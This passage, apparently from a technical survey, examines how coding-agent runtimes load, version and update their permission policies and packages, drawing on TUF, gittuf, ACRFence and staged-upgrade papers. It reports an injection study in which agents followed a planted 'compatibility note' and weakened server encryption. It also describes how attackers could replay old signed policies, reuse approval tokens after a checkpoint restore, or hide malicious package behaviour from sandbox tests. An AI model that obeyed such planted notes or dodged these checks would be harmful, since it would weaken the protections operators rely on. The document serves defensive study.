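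The 40 episodes used a simulated configuration. With a real configuration file for OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, the note worked in 20 of 20 episodes, a smaller sample that Han treats as preliminary. The result also varied by model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the change in 19 of 20 episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in none of 30. Given a different request, however, the same line of Claude models removed signature checks on software releases in 20 of 20 episodes. The recommendation's format also mattered. It worked in only one of 20 episodes when it came as a ready-made code change instead of prose. OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5.1, so the 40 of 40 result is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often current agents would make the change.

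A warning in the agent's own instructions stopped the downgrade completely when it named that kind of change, but it did not generalise. In 23 of 40 episodes of another test, the agent kept the stronger method but weakened a key-lifetime setting, which the warning hadn't mentioned. The compatibility note looks exactly like an honest one, and a tool for detecting malicious instructions missed it every time.

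A reviewer of a change to a runtime's policy has an advantage that Han's server administrators lacked, because the runtime can compare the old and new policies and show which denials or prompts the change would remove. The reviewer can then judge the lost protection without deciding whether the stated reason for the change is true.

### When the policy fails to load

The server kept working after the downgrade, which is what Han's title refers to. It started, accepted its configuration and served its clients, so no ordinary test revealed the downgrade. In one group of 20 runs without an attacker, the agent made a different mistake in nine, adding methods that the software no longer supported. The server then failed to start, so the first routine check found the error. Similarly, a runtime that can't load its policy can either stop, which people will notice, or keep running with less protection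 and appear healthy.

Suppose a company distributes a policy that stops its agents from reading credential files. An administrator leaves out a bracket while editing it, and the runtime can't parse the result. If the runtime treats the failure as an empty policy, every machine that received the file loses the deny rule. Progent would then block every call, because no rule allows any. Claude Code's Manual mode would still ask before most risky actions, but a runtime in a bypass mode would no longer stop the agent from reading credential files.

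If a runtime continues without a policy when it can't load one, removing the rules is easier than rewriting them. An attacker only has to damage the policy file or block the connection to the server that supplies it. Signing the policy doesn't help if the runtime also continues after a failed signature check, because it would reject the altered rules and then run with none.

Software other than agents often continues in this way. The malicious Nx releases had no provenance attestation, although recent genuine releases did. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's account of the attack, Strumpflohner (2025) explains that this absence helped the team detect the releases but did not stop npm users from installing them. Han cites a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, CVE-2026-2673, in which a server set up for the stronger kind of key exchange could complete a connection with the older kind. Recent versions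 of OpenSSH print a warning about such a connection but still report success to any script that called them, so the warning is little use to an agent running overnight.

Refusing every action is the safest response to a broken policy file for most coding agents, because a few hours without an agent rarely does lasting harm. It also makes the fault visible. However, anyone who can break the file can stop all the agents, and so can an administrator's typo. If that happens often, developers will be tempted to start their agents with the checks switched off, which would leave them less protected than before. Stopping can also be dangerous when an agent is halfway through moving a database or is keeping a service running. Such an agent needs a planned way to finish or undo the current step.

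Letting the agent read but not write still gives too little protection if the agent can also reach the network. In the Nx attack, the agents' job was to find files, and other code sent them out.

For many operators, falling back to the last valid policy is a better compromise. The runtime keeps a copy of the most recent policy that loaded and passed its checks, stored where the agent can't write to it, and uses that copy when a new policy fails. Work continues under rules the operator approved. But the copy may lack a recent update, such as one that blocks a package the company has just found to be malicious. An attacker could also keep blocking updates to hold the old policy in force.

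A time limit reduces both problems. The runtime could use the saved policy for, say, a day while alerting the operator, and then refuse new actions until it loads a current one. A machine with no saved policy should refuse actions from the start. The right period depends on the work. A coding agent can work with a short one, while an agent that monitors a hospital's equipment might need a longer period and a person on call.

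A policy may come from several files, so the runtime also has to handle cases where only some of them load. Skipping a file that contains only allow rules is usually safe, because the agent asks for approval more often. Skipping a file that contains deny rules, or that sets the mode or the sandbox, can permit something the operator had refused. If the runtime can't read a file, it can't determine which settings the file contained, so it should use the last valid version of that file or stop.

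An operator can test how a runtime handles a damaged policy by installing a malformed one on a test machine and asking the agent to do something harmless that the real policy denies. Repeating the test with the policy server disconnected is worthwhile, since the runtime may handle a missing policy differently.

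## Old versions accepted as current

A runtime that falls back on its last valid policy needs a way to identify which valid policy is the latest, and a signature doesn't provide one. An old policy's signature stays valid after the operator issues a replacement, because the old file hasn't changed. An attacker who kept a copy of last month's policy can present it today, and a runtime that checks only signatures will accept it.

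Pinned packages have a related weakness, because a runtime that checks a plugin against the pin in a marketplace's catalogue needs the current catalogue. If an attacker delivers an old, correctly signed one, its pins may point to versions with flaws that later releases fixed. The attacker can then exploit one of those flaws instead of writing a malicious plugin.

### Three attacks on package managers

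Much of what people know about this problem comes from package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. *A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten of them. It assumed an attacker who can answer a computer's download requests, has old signed packages, and knows how to exploit some of them. The attacker has no signing key and knows of no flaw in the latest version of any package.

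Getting into that position was easy. Most Linux distributions let outside organisations run mirrors, which are servers with copies of the official packages. The researchers invented a company and an administrator, leased a server for $200 a month and offered mirrors to five distributions. All five accepted, and military and government computers were among those that then connected.

In a rollback attack, which Cappos and colleagues call a replay attack, the attacker supplies a version older than one the client has already seen. Most package managers of the time would not replace an installed package with an older one, so the attack worked mainly when someone installed a package for the first time.

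In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps supplying the version that the client already has. A rule against older versions doesn't prevent this, because the client never moves to an older version. *Attacks on Package Managers* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues) gives the example of an insecure version of the encryption library OpenSSL. A malicious mirror can keep a client on that version by resending the old list of files that includes it, because the list's signature is still valid.

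In a mixed-version attack, the attacker combines files that were each current at some time but never at the same time. This works when each package has its own signature, because the attacker can pick the most vulnerable old version of every one. If the publisher instead signs a single list covering all the packages, the attacker has to supply them all as they were on one date. An agent runtime would be open to this attack if, for example, its permission rules and sandbox settings came in separately signed files, since an attacker could then pair this month's rules with last year's sandbox settings.

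All ten package managers were vulnerable to freeze attacks. Three, including Debian's APT, signed a single list that already had a timestamp, but they never checked whether a new list was older than the previous one. Cappos and colleagues recommended adding that check to guard against rollback and an expiry date to guard against freezing. They added a signed list with an expiry date to Stork, a package manager used by researchers, and measured an overhead of 2% to 5%. In February 2009, Samuel and Cappos reported in *package managers still vulnerable* that most major projects had begun to address the flaws but that some of the most popular still didn't fully protect their users.

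### The checks in The Update Framework

The Update Framework, usually called TUF, is a specification for secure software updates that grew out of this research. It works for any kind of file, so an operator could use it for policies as well as packages. It divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role states which keys the other roles use.
- The targets role lists the hash and size of every file that clients may install.
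- The snapshot role lists the current version number of every targets file.
- The timestamp role gives the hash and version number of the current snapshot.

The timestamp key has to be online because an automated process uses it to sign a new timestamp file at short intervals. TUF advises keeping the keys of the other three roles offline. A role can also require signatures from several keys, so an attacker who steals one key cannot sign for that role.

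A client that looks for an update makes its checks in this order:

1. It records the time, which it uses for all the expiry checks that follow, and loads the root file it already trusts. The first root file has to come with the client software.
2. It fetches newer root files one at a time. Each must have a version number exactly one higher than the last and enough signatures from both the old and the new root keys. The newest must not have expired.
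3. It fetches the timestamp file and checks its signatures. Neither the file's own number nor the snapshot number in it may be lower than the one the client has stored, and the file must not have expired. If the file's number hasn't changed, there is nothing new and the client stops.
4. It fetches the snapshot, whose version must match the timestamp file, as must its hash if the timestamp file gives one. The client then checks the signatures. No targets file may have a lower number than before or be missing from the list, and the snapshot must not have expired.
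5. It fetches the targets file and compares it with the snapshot in the same way, then checks its signatures and expiry date.
6. It downloads the package or policy itself, up to the listed size, and compares its hash with the one in the targets file.

The version comparisons stop rollback attacks. Matching each file against the one before it stops an attacker from mixing versions, and the expiry dates limit how long a freeze can last. An attacker who steals only the timestamp key can prolong a freeze by signing new timestamp files for an old snapshot, but only until that snapshot expires.

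An attacker who controls the connection can still stop a client from updating. TUF guarantees only that the client will detect the blocked updates, and it leaves the response to the software that uses it. An agent runtime must then either stop or continue with its saved policy, just as it must when a policy file is damaged.

Implementations of these checks can also have bugs. According to Cybersecurity Help, versions 0.1.0 to 0.2.0 of TUF's Go implementation had errors in the rollback checks for every role except root, so an attacker could make clients install old software. Amazon's client, tough, had similar faults before version 0.20.0. According to thenote.app's *Issue with tough, versions prior to 0.20.0 (Multiple CVEs)*, it did not check the root file's version number, failed to detect some rollbacks and stored timestamp files it had just rejected. A vendor that adopts TUF should therefore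 test its implementation with old signed files as well as files with bad signatures.

The Agent Plugins format doesn't require plugins to have a version number. A marketplace could still use TUF, because TUF compares numbers and dates stored in its own files rather than in the package.

### An attacker presents policy 6

Suppose a company signs policy 6 on 1 March. The policy expires on 8 March and lets agents contact a file-sharing host. On 4 March, the company learns that attackers are using the host to collect stolen files, so it issues policy 7, which blocks the host. An attacker who controls the connection through which agents receive policies, but doesn't have the company's signing key, then sends them policy 6.

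A runtime can store the highest policy number it has accepted, *m*. It then accepts a policy with number *n* and expiry date *e* at time *t* only if the signature is valid and

*n* ≥ *m* and *t* < *e*

After accepting the policy, it sets *m* to *n*. The table shows what each part of the test contributes.

| What the runtime checks | Agent that has already loaded policy 7 | Agent that has seen only policy 6 |
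|---|---|---|
| Signature | Accepts policy 6 at any time | Keeps policy 6 indefinitely |
| Signature and stored number | Refuses policy 6 | Keeps policy 6 indefinitely |
| Signature and expiry date | Accepts policy 6 until 8 March | Keeps policy 6 until 8 March |
| All three | Refuses policy 6 | Keeps policy 6 until 8 March |
| All three, after losing the stored number | Accepts policy 6 until 8 March | Keeps policy 6 until 8 March |

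If agents check only the signature, the attacker can reopen the host on every agent. The stored number prevents this on agents that have loaded policy 7, because 6 is less than 7. It does not protect an agent that was switched off on 4 March, since that agent's stored number is still 6. Only the expiry date protects that agent, and the host still stays open for up to four days after the company decided to block it.

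A shorter lifetime would reduce the delay, but the company would have to sign more often, even in weeks when nothing changes. With a lifetime of one hour, a two-hour failure of the signing service would leave every agent without a valid policy. Frequent signing would also require keeping the policy key online, where an attacker can steal it more easily. TUF avoids keeping that key online by giving the short lifetime to a small timestamp file instead. The policy can be signed with an offline key and last for months, while an automated service confirms about every hour that it is still current.

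Checking an expiry date also depends on the agent's clock. An attacker who can set that clock back to 7 March can make the agent accept the expired policy, so the runtime needs a time source that the attacker can't control.

### When the client forgets

The situation in the last row of the table is common because developers often run agents in containers that they delete after each job, and every new container starts without a stored number. Restoring a computer from a backup also restores an older number. In both cases, the expiry date is the only defence against an old policy.

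Routine cache cleaning can have the same effect. Morphir's *tool release metadata*, the documentation of an open-source project that uses TUF, states that cleaning the cache must never remove the trusted root file, and treats the cached timestamp and snapshot files as disposable. Keeping the root file lets the client still recognise the right keys. But TUF's rollback checks compare new timestamp and snapshot files with the stored ones, so a client that has deleted the stored files can't make this comparison unless it keeps their version numbers elsewhere.

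An operator can reduce the problem by writing a minimum policy version number into the container image and raising it with each rebuild. This protects against any policy older than the image. For stronger protection, the number has to be stored where restoring the agent's disk can't change it.

One such place is a separate service such as PALÆMON, described in *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020). PALÆMON stores an expected tag for each application, a hash covering all of its files. If somebody restores an older copy of the files, the tag no longer matches. In the paper's example, a customer who has paid to run a program a limited number of times restores its earlier state to get more runs. PALÆMON also requires several stakeholders to approve any change to a security policy. If at most *f* of them are dishonest or careless, *f* + 1 approvals guarantee that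 at least one reliable stakeholder agreed.

The other place is a hardware counter that can only go up. A system combines a hash of its current state with the counter's value and signs the result. When it later loads the state, it rejects any state whose recorded value differs from the counter. Restoring old files therefore fails, because the attacker can't lower the counter to match them.

### gittuf's missing policy number

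A policy system can check signatures, keep an ordered log and still accept an old policy. This happened in gittuf, an open-source tool that gives a Git repository signed rules about who may change what. It finds the current policy by reading a log of changes to the repository. When a log entry points to a new policy, gittuf checks that enough holders of the current policy's root keys signed the new one.

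According to Mondoo's copy of the vulnerability advisory, anyone who could write to this log could add a new entry, in the right place, that pointed to an old policy. The root keys often stay the same from one policy to the next, so the old policy passed the signature check.

Changing the root keys limited the attack. Suppose policy A needs signatures from Alice and Bob, and policy B replaces Bob with Carol. An attacker can't go back from B to A, because Carol never signed A. The attacker also needs permission to write to the log. On many projects only the maintainers have this permission, although the company that hosts the repository could also write to the log. The advisory rates the flaw 6.0 out of 10. That seems fair, since the tool is meant to restrict what people with access to a repository can do, and the possible attackers are among those people.

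Version 0.14.0 of gittuf fixed the flaw by giving all policy metadata a number that increases with every update. A replayed policy now has a lower number than the current one. Policies created before this version have no number, so a project that upgrades gittuf is presumably protected only after someone updates its policy metadata with the new version.

### Going back on purpose

Operators sometimes have a good reason to return to an old policy. Policy 7 might block a host that the company's build system needs, and restoring policy 6 would be the quickest fix. But the agents are set to reject policy 6. An exception, such as an option to accept any older policy, would let attackers restore old policies too.

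The safe way to restore policy 6 is to copy its contents into a new file, number the file 8 and sign it. Agents accept policy 8 because its number is higher, and then refuse both 6 and 7. An attacker can't do the same without the signing key. The operator should still compare policies 6 and 7 first, because restoring all of policy 6 also removes any useful restriction that policy 7 added. Package authors can withdraw a bad release in the same way, by publishing the earlier code under a new version number.

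If agents accept only increasing version numbers, an attacker can block later updates by issuing a policy with a very high number. Suppose an attacker briefly gets the signing key and issues a policy numbered 1,000,000. Even after the company replaces the key, agents that stored that number will refuse the company's policy 8 because its number is lower. TUF calls this a fast-forward attack. TUF clients recover by deleting their stored timestamp and snapshot files when a new root file replaces the keys for those roles.

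A policy system can do the same with an epoch, a second number that the runtime compares before the version. The runtime compares versions only if the epochs are equal, so policy 8 of epoch 2 replaces policy 1,000,000 of epoch 1. A separate offline key should control the epoch, because an attacker with the ordinary signing key could otherwise raise it too.

Reissuing works well for a single file, but it is more awkward when an operator has to return programs, settings and data to the same earlier point. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, point out that earlier systems based on hardware counters treat every rollback as an attack, although administrators routinely roll back when a new release fails. They propose REBOUND, which allows controlled rollbacks. A trusted component called a reference monitor handles every change of state. Anyone who wants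 to roll back has to declare it, and the monitor checks the request against a policy and records who asked and why in a tamper-evident log. It also includes the event in the next signed state.

Including the release history in the signed state prevents an attack on rollbacks. When an administrator wants to undo a release and asks the storage system for a list of earlier ones, an attacker who controls the storage could return an old list with valid signatures that still offers a version the company has since banned as unsafe. The administrator would then authorise a rollback to that version. Under REBOUND, the current state covers both the list and the bans, so the old list fails the check.

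Burke and colleagues tested REBOUND on software builds in GitLab. It added less than a second to simple builds and less than 5% to the duration of complex ones. After 100 releases, an update or rollback took between half a second and a second per object. These delays would be acceptable for agent policies, which change much less often than builds run. It would be harder to provide the trusted hardware and to modify each application so that its changes go through the monitor. The monitor also cannot check whether an authorised administrator has a good reason for a rollback, although the log would show who did it.

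### Agents that keep using a policy they read earlier

An agent can also act on an outdated policy without any attacker, because the policy may change while the agent is working. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deny Without Disabling* with teams of two, four or eight language-model agents. Each team proposed an action, such as sending a record to a certain destination, and the policy on that action then reversed. The new policy allowed the action in half of the 240 evaluations and denied it in the other half.

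The researchers compared three ways of handling the policy change. In the first, the agents used the cached policy they had read before the change. In the second, the agents reread the current policy before proposing the action. The third added a runtime check, called a version gate, which accepted a proposal only if it correctly identified the action, the current policy version and the earlier messages that the action came from.

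| Method | Actions that violated the current policy | Authorised actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Cached policy | 120 of 240 | 0 of 120 |
| Current policy read again | 1 of 240 | 120 of 120 |
| Current policy read again, with version gate | 0 of 240 | 83 of 120 |

The result in the first row follows almost directly from the experiment's design. Every policy had reversed, so an agent that obeyed the old version was wrong each time. It took the 120 actions that had become forbidden and skipped the 120 that had become permitted. Policies rarely reverse in the middle of a task in ordinary use, so the 50% violation rate does not estimate how often cached policies cause harm.

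The other two rows are more informative. The version gate prevented one violation but also blocked 37 authorised actions (31%), probably mostly because of errors in the accompanying details. In a second experiment, which had no gate, agents that had read the current policy completed all 120 authorised actions, but only 72% of their proposals correctly recorded the policy version and the source messages. A gate would have refused the rest. In another part of the study, the runtime rejected a permitted action because the model had added a full stop to the name of the record.

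Whether the strict check is worth using depends on the action. For money transfers, an operator might accept that the check blocks a third of authorised attempts, because a person can complete those by hand. Developers would soon look for a way to turn the check off if it blocked that many ordinary file edits.

Asking the agent to correct a rejected proposal didn't help. Zhang and colleagues gave agents a message identifying the mismatch and one chance to rewrite the proposal, but none of the 240 new proposals met all the requirements. A better repair is probably to have the runtime fill in the details, since it already has a record of which policy is in force and which messages it delivered. In preliminary tests of a related task, models recorded the sources completely in 69% of cases, while the runtime did so in every case. The researchers didn't test this approach together with a change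 of policy. Newer models may also copy such details more reliably than those in the study, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B.

In most coding agents, the runtime, not the model, applies the permission rules. If the runtime loads the policy only when a session starts, the rules can become out of date during a session that lasts all day. The runtime could fetch the small timestamp file before each risky action and load the full policy only if the version number it lists has changed.

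### Approvals that return with a saved state

Many agent runtimes save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that a user can return to after a mistake. Restoring a checkpoint brings back whatever the agent held at that moment, including permissions it has since used up. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, warns more generally that a stored credential can give access long after the user meant it to end. The survey found that researchers have paid more attention to how agents collect and retrieve stored information than to how to control it or undo its effects.

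*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a dishonest employee could exploit this. A customer called Alice asks a company to delete her data. The employee's agent gets a manager's approval in the form of a single-use token, which is a piece of signed data that the deletion service accepts as proof. The agent uses the token to delete Alice's data. The employee then restores the agent to its state just after the approval. The agent has the token again and no memory of having used it, and the employee tells it to delete Bob's data instead.

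If the deletion service checks only the token's signature, it accepts the token a second time, because the signature is still valid. This happened in both of the researchers' attempts. When the service kept a list of used tokens, it refused every reuse. Two attempts are very few, but more would hardly change the conclusion, because a signature check alone cannot detect reuse. The researchers ran the tests in Claude Code with the Qwen3-32B model and simulated services. They also cite a reported bug in HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after somebody restored the database from a backup.

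Restoring a checkpoint can also repeat an action. In another experiment, an agent made a bank transfer, crashed and returned to a checkpoint from before the transfer. Banks commonly recognise a repeated request by its reference number, but the model generated a new number when it repeated the transfer, so the simulated bank treated the request as new. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without a restore. A payee who runs one of the agent's tools could cause the crash deliberately. Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover tool actions in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

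The proposed defence, ACRFence, sits between the agent and its tools and records every action that can't be undone. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with this record. If the call has the same meaning as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the earlier result without repeating the action. If the call differs in substance, for instance by having a different recipient, ACRFence blocks it until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. If the call reuses a spent credential, ACRFence notifies the agent before it attempts the call.

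The researchers haven't built ACRFence yet, so its effectiveness hasn't been measured. They acknowledge that the model that compares calls could misjudge one or be deceived by an attacker. A warning to the agent is also weak protection against an employee who is giving the agent its orders. The service that carries out the action is better placed to refuse, since restoring the agent doesn't change the service's list of used tokens. The approval could also name the customer, so that a token valid only for deleting Alice's data couldn't be used to delete Bob's, even if the service had lost its list.

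An approval can also go out of date because the operator changes the policy. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual design without test results, requires every autonomous action to carry an authorisation that a separate component verifies. If each authorisation also included the policy's epoch, the operator could cancel all outstanding authorisations by raising the epoch. An agent restored from a checkpoint would then have to request authorisation again, if the component that checks the epoch keeps the current value outside the checkpoint.

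## Checking an upgrade before it becomes active

A version number can show that an upgrade is newer than the installed package, and a signature can show that it came from the usual author. The operator still has to decide whether to let it run, because a genuine upgrade can change what the package can do, how it behaves, or how well the current policy covers it.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives an example from Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on a developer's computer. In version 0.1.34, its command tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an input that selects the shell, the program that interprets the command. The change is backward compatible because every old call still works. But the operator may have written command rules for one shell, and the same command can do something different in another.

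A skill can also change an agent's behaviour without new permissions. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared old and revised versions of skills on 80 tasks. Four agents took the required action more often with the revised versions, by an average of 23 percentage points. An honest author wants this effect from a revision, but a harmful edit could work the same way.

Often nobody decides whether to approve the new version. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a modified skill inherits the original approval. Ameur and colleagues surveyed eight MCP clients, development kits and scanners in September 2026. They could determine how six of them handle an approved tool that starts accepting new inputs, and none of the six requested approval again.

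### Seven stages

*Governed Capability Evolution* treats each new version as a candidate that must pass through several stages while the old version stays in use. The paper's stages are for robots, but most also apply to agent runtimes.

| Stage | Input | Test | Result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registration | The new version, its origin, and its declared permissions, dependencies and risk | None yet, since this stage only records the candidate | An unrecorded version can't go further |
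| 2. Compatibility validation | Old and new descriptions, the current policy and the place of use | Can the system still call the package, and does the policy cover it? | Rejection or human review |
| 3. Sandbox evaluation | Standard tasks, some with delays or missing tools | Success, violations, anomalies, retries and recovery | Rejection or more testing |
| 4. Shadow deployment | The live inputs that the active version receives | How far does the candidate's behaviour differ from the active version's? | Rejection or a return to testing |
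| 5. Gated activation | All earlier results and the place of use | Do they meet the thresholds for that place? | Restricted use, human approval or rejection |
| 6. Monitoring | Records of real use | Has performance, behaviour or recovery become worse? | Restriction, a call to a person, or rollback |
| 7. Rollback and audit | The saved old version and the candidate's full record | Does the old version work safely again? | The system has no safe version to return to |

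Because a failed rollback is so serious, the paper makes recoverability a condition of activation. It is one of four compatibility checks, along with interface, policy and behaviour. A package that fails the interface check is rejected immediately, while one with doubtful behaviour may continue in the sandbox, where it can do no harm.

The policy check estimates how much of what the package can do the current policy constrains:

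*coverage* = *ways of acting that the policy constrains* / *all ways in which the package can act*

Coverage must exceed a set threshold, and no high-risk action may be left uncovered. The result applies to one version of the package under one version of the policy, so a change to either requires a new check. This includes rollbacks, because an old package may not fit a policy that the operator has since rewritten. A runtime would have to track these pairs itself. *Anumati* (2026), which is about the terms services set for the agents calling them, notes that MCP defines neither a versioned usage policy nor a standard record of consent.

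The behavioural check compares measurements from actual runs. In the paper's example, a new version of a grasping package uses 40% more force and skips a check of the object's alignment. Each grasp stays under the force limit, so a policy that examines one action at a time detects no violation. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the rollback procedure relied on the skipped alignment check.

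For skills, the sandbox stage can reuse tests written for earlier versions. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) reruns the same test cases on every revision, including checks on the order of steps, such as whether the agent read the database before allocating anything. The paper suggests using the results to decide whether to accept a revision, but doesn't evaluate this use. *AEVAL* (2026) warns against letting the agent that runs a skill also grade it. Agents tend to work around a faulty skill until something succeeds and then truthfully report success, which makes the skill look better than it is.

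In a shadow deployment, the active version does the work while the candidate receives the same input, and the candidate's output is recorded but not used. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses of language models. Shadow deployment is harder with an agent than with a program that only answers questions, because each step an agent takes usually depends on the result of the previous one. If the candidate can't actually send an email or change a file, the runtime has to simulate the result, and the comparison between versions becomes less reliable with each step.

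### When to ask for consent again

Browsers already disable an extension if an update adds a permission, as Ameur and colleagues point out. They propose a similar rule for MCP tools, based on the schema, which is the server's description of the inputs a tool accepts. Some inputs carry authority because they determine what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. Let *V*(*S*) be the combinations of values that these inputs can take under schema *S*. The runtime may keep an approval when the schema changes to *S*′ only if

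*V*(*S*′) ⊆ *V*(*S*)

Progent also compares policies this way. The inputs have to be compared together, because removing a requirement to fill in at least one of two fields allows both to be left empty, even though neither field accepts a new value. By default, the rule treats every input as carrying authority, so an author can't avoid the check by giving a dangerous input a harmless name.

The researchers applied this rule and three simpler ones to 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published over 21 months. They found 580 changes that kept every old call valid, and 412 of these widened at least one input.

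| When the runtime asks again | Requests about existing tools | Of the 412 widenings, accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| After any change to the tool's definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| After any change to its inputs | 1,197 | 0 |
| When the change may allow new values | 645 | 0 |
| When old calls might stop working | 617 | 412 |

Many of the 412 widenings are probably harmless. The researchers identified by hand at least 76 changes that added or widened an input that carries authority. These came from a small group of popular servers, so they show that the problem occurs but not how common it is.

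Even 645 requests may be too many for people to read, and under every rule they would also have to review the 907 tools that the servers added. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes how users who habitually click "allow" without reviewing the request gradually grant more than they meant to. Grouping related changes would help. For example, one server added the same two inputs to 37 tools, and a single request could cover all of them.

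### A document reader that adds network access

Suppose a company uses version 2 of a package that reads documents in a project folder and answers questions about them. Version 3 can also look up the sources that a document cites.

The runtime first compares the permissions each version declares. Version 2 may read the project folder, and version 3 may also connect to any internet host. Together, these permissions would let the package send confidential documents anywhere. The runtime also finds a policy rule that allows all of the package's tools without a prompt. That rule was reasonable when the package only read files, but it would now cover the new lookup tool, so the operator narrows it.

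The runtime then asks the operator for consent again. The request should show that the package could not use the network before, that version 3 would have access to any host, and that the package can already read the project's documents. It should also include the option to keep version 2. The operator agrees to further testing but limits version 3's network access to two citation services.

Version 3 reads invented documents in the sandbox. The runtime records each attempted connection and returns a prepared answer, so nothing leaves the machine. A request containing the title of a cited article is expected, but if a request contains a paragraph from a document, the operator rejects the upgrade.

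If the sandbox results are good, version 3 runs in shadow mode on real documents while version 2 continues to answer users. The runtime must still block real connections at this stage, because a lookup request could leak confidential text even if version 3's answers are discarded.

The operator activates version 3 if it has requested access to only the two citation services and sent only what a lookup needs. The runtime keeps version 2 available and returns to it if the new version tries to contact a third host. If version 3 can't work without access to every host, the operator rejects it and stays with version 2.

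### Results from simulated robots

*Governed Capability Evolution* tested its stages on a simulated robot arm with packages for grasping, aligning and placing objects. The researchers made six good upgrades and eight faulty ones for each package, 42 in total. The faults included changed interfaces, wider permissions, worse behaviour and weaker recovery.

The compatibility checks blocked 18 of the 24 faulty upgrades and none of the 18 good ones. The six faulty upgrades that passed were borderline cases, which the researchers say later stages caught. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers designed the faults around the four things the system checks, and the good upgrades scored at least 0.99 out of 1 on every check. Real upgrades are harder to separate, since a legitimate upgrade to a document reader that adds network access would look much like one of the faulty upgrades that widened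 permissions.

Small changes to the thresholds also had a large effect. Loosening them by 10% cut the share of faulty upgrades blocked from 75% to 37.5%, and tightening them by 10% raised it to 100%.

A second experiment, repeated 15 times, compared three systems over six rounds of upgrades. One never upgraded, one installed every new version immediately, and the third used the staged process.

| Result in the last round | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Staged upgrades |
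|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The staged system avoided every unsafe activation. The 60% rate for immediate upgrades is less precise than it looks, because its standard deviation of 49 points is possible only if each repetition scored 0% or 100%. Nine of the 15 repetitions therefore activated an unsafe version in the last round.

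These figures don't support the paper's claim that staging preserves most of the benefit of upgrading. Immediate upgrades raised task completion by 7.4 percentage points and staged ones by 1.9, about a quarter as much. That difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish how much staging reduces the benefit.

Another result suggests that strict checks can also reject many good upgrades. The system blocked all faulty upgrades under three increasingly strict sets of rules, while the reported "false-accept rate" rose from 54% to 64%. The paper defines this rate as the share of faulty upgrades that the system activated, which would be zero if it blocked them all. The surrounding text suggests that the rate is instead the share of good upgrades that the system rejected. If so, it rejected more than half of them even under the loosest rules.

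Shadow deployment revealed 40% of the regressions found before activation, including all cases of unstable retries, which the sandbox had missed. After activation, the researchers introduced faults such as sensor noise and delays, and the system returned safely to the old version in about 80% of attempts. A real robot would probably do worse, because the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly. The researchers also estimated, mostly by recalculating from recordings of the full system, that unsafe activations would rise from 0% to 6.2% without shadow deployment and to 10.4% without monitoring.

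### Checking each call after activation

An admitted package still needs a check each time the agent uses it. In a separate simulation, Qin and colleagues, from the same group, tested both package admission and the policy check on each request.

The full system intercepted 97.2% of unauthorised actions. This fell to 50.9% without package admission, 56.7% without the policy check, and 79.3% without the human approval step. Each check therefore stopped many actions that the others let through, which supports keeping package approval separate from permission for individual calls.

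All the violations were artificial. In each trial, the program randomly picked one of six packages and one of four settings. Half the trials included an unauthorised action, such as using a restricted object or entering a forbidden zone. The other half had a problem during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. Real attackers would choose the violations most likely to succeed. The simulation used only one type of robot, an arm on a mobile base, so the percentages can't be transferred to coding agents.

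The system never blocked a legitimate action, but Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. Monitoring during execution detected 61.3% of violations, a figure that depends even more on the simulation's design because the researchers had set the monitor's detection probability to an average of 60%.

### When the declaration is false

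Both systems start from what a package declares about itself, and neither paper describes a test in which the declaration is false. For example, the document reader's developer could leave network access out of version 3's declaration and label that version low risk.

Registration and compatibility validation would accept the package's false description. Asking the operator for consent again wouldn't help, because they would see the same description. Gated activation adds no new evidence about the package, so it could reveal that the description is false only if an earlier test had already found a problem.

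The sandbox is the first stage that could expose a compromised upgrade. If the package tries to connect to a host it didn't declare, the runtime can reject the upgrade. Like a scan before installation, the sandbox test reveals only the behaviour it triggers. Shadow deployment adds real documents and more varied requests, which may trigger behaviour that the sandbox didn't. But a package can pass both stages if it waits two weeks before acting or detects that its connections are failing.

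Monitoring can detect the first real connection. But if it reports the connection without blocking it, the package may already have sent the document, and restoring version 2 won't undo that. The audit record would then help the operator find out which documents the package had read.

A runtime can make some false declarations useless by enforcing them. If version 3 declares no network access and the runtime therefore blocks all its connections, leaving out the permission gains the author nothing. This doesn't work for a risk label, which limits nothing by itself. It also doesn't help if the author truthfully declares a connection to a citation service and then hides stolen text in the lookups.

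Ameur and colleagues' rule has a similar limit. In their staged tests, no rule, not even the strictest, caught a change of behaviour behind an identical schema. An attacker could also combine harmful new behaviour with a narrower schema. Their rule would allow that upgrade without a prompt, whereas a rule that requires a prompt after every change would at least lead to a review.

### Staging and urgent fixes

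Automated checks add little delay. The tests before activation took two to five seconds per upgrade on the simulated arm, and Ameur and colleagues' comparison took at most 10.5 seconds. Waiting for people to respond and observing real use take much longer. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends giving a changed prompt to 5–10% of traffic and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a proposal for a longer process, which adds an independent review between this kind of limited release and the general one.

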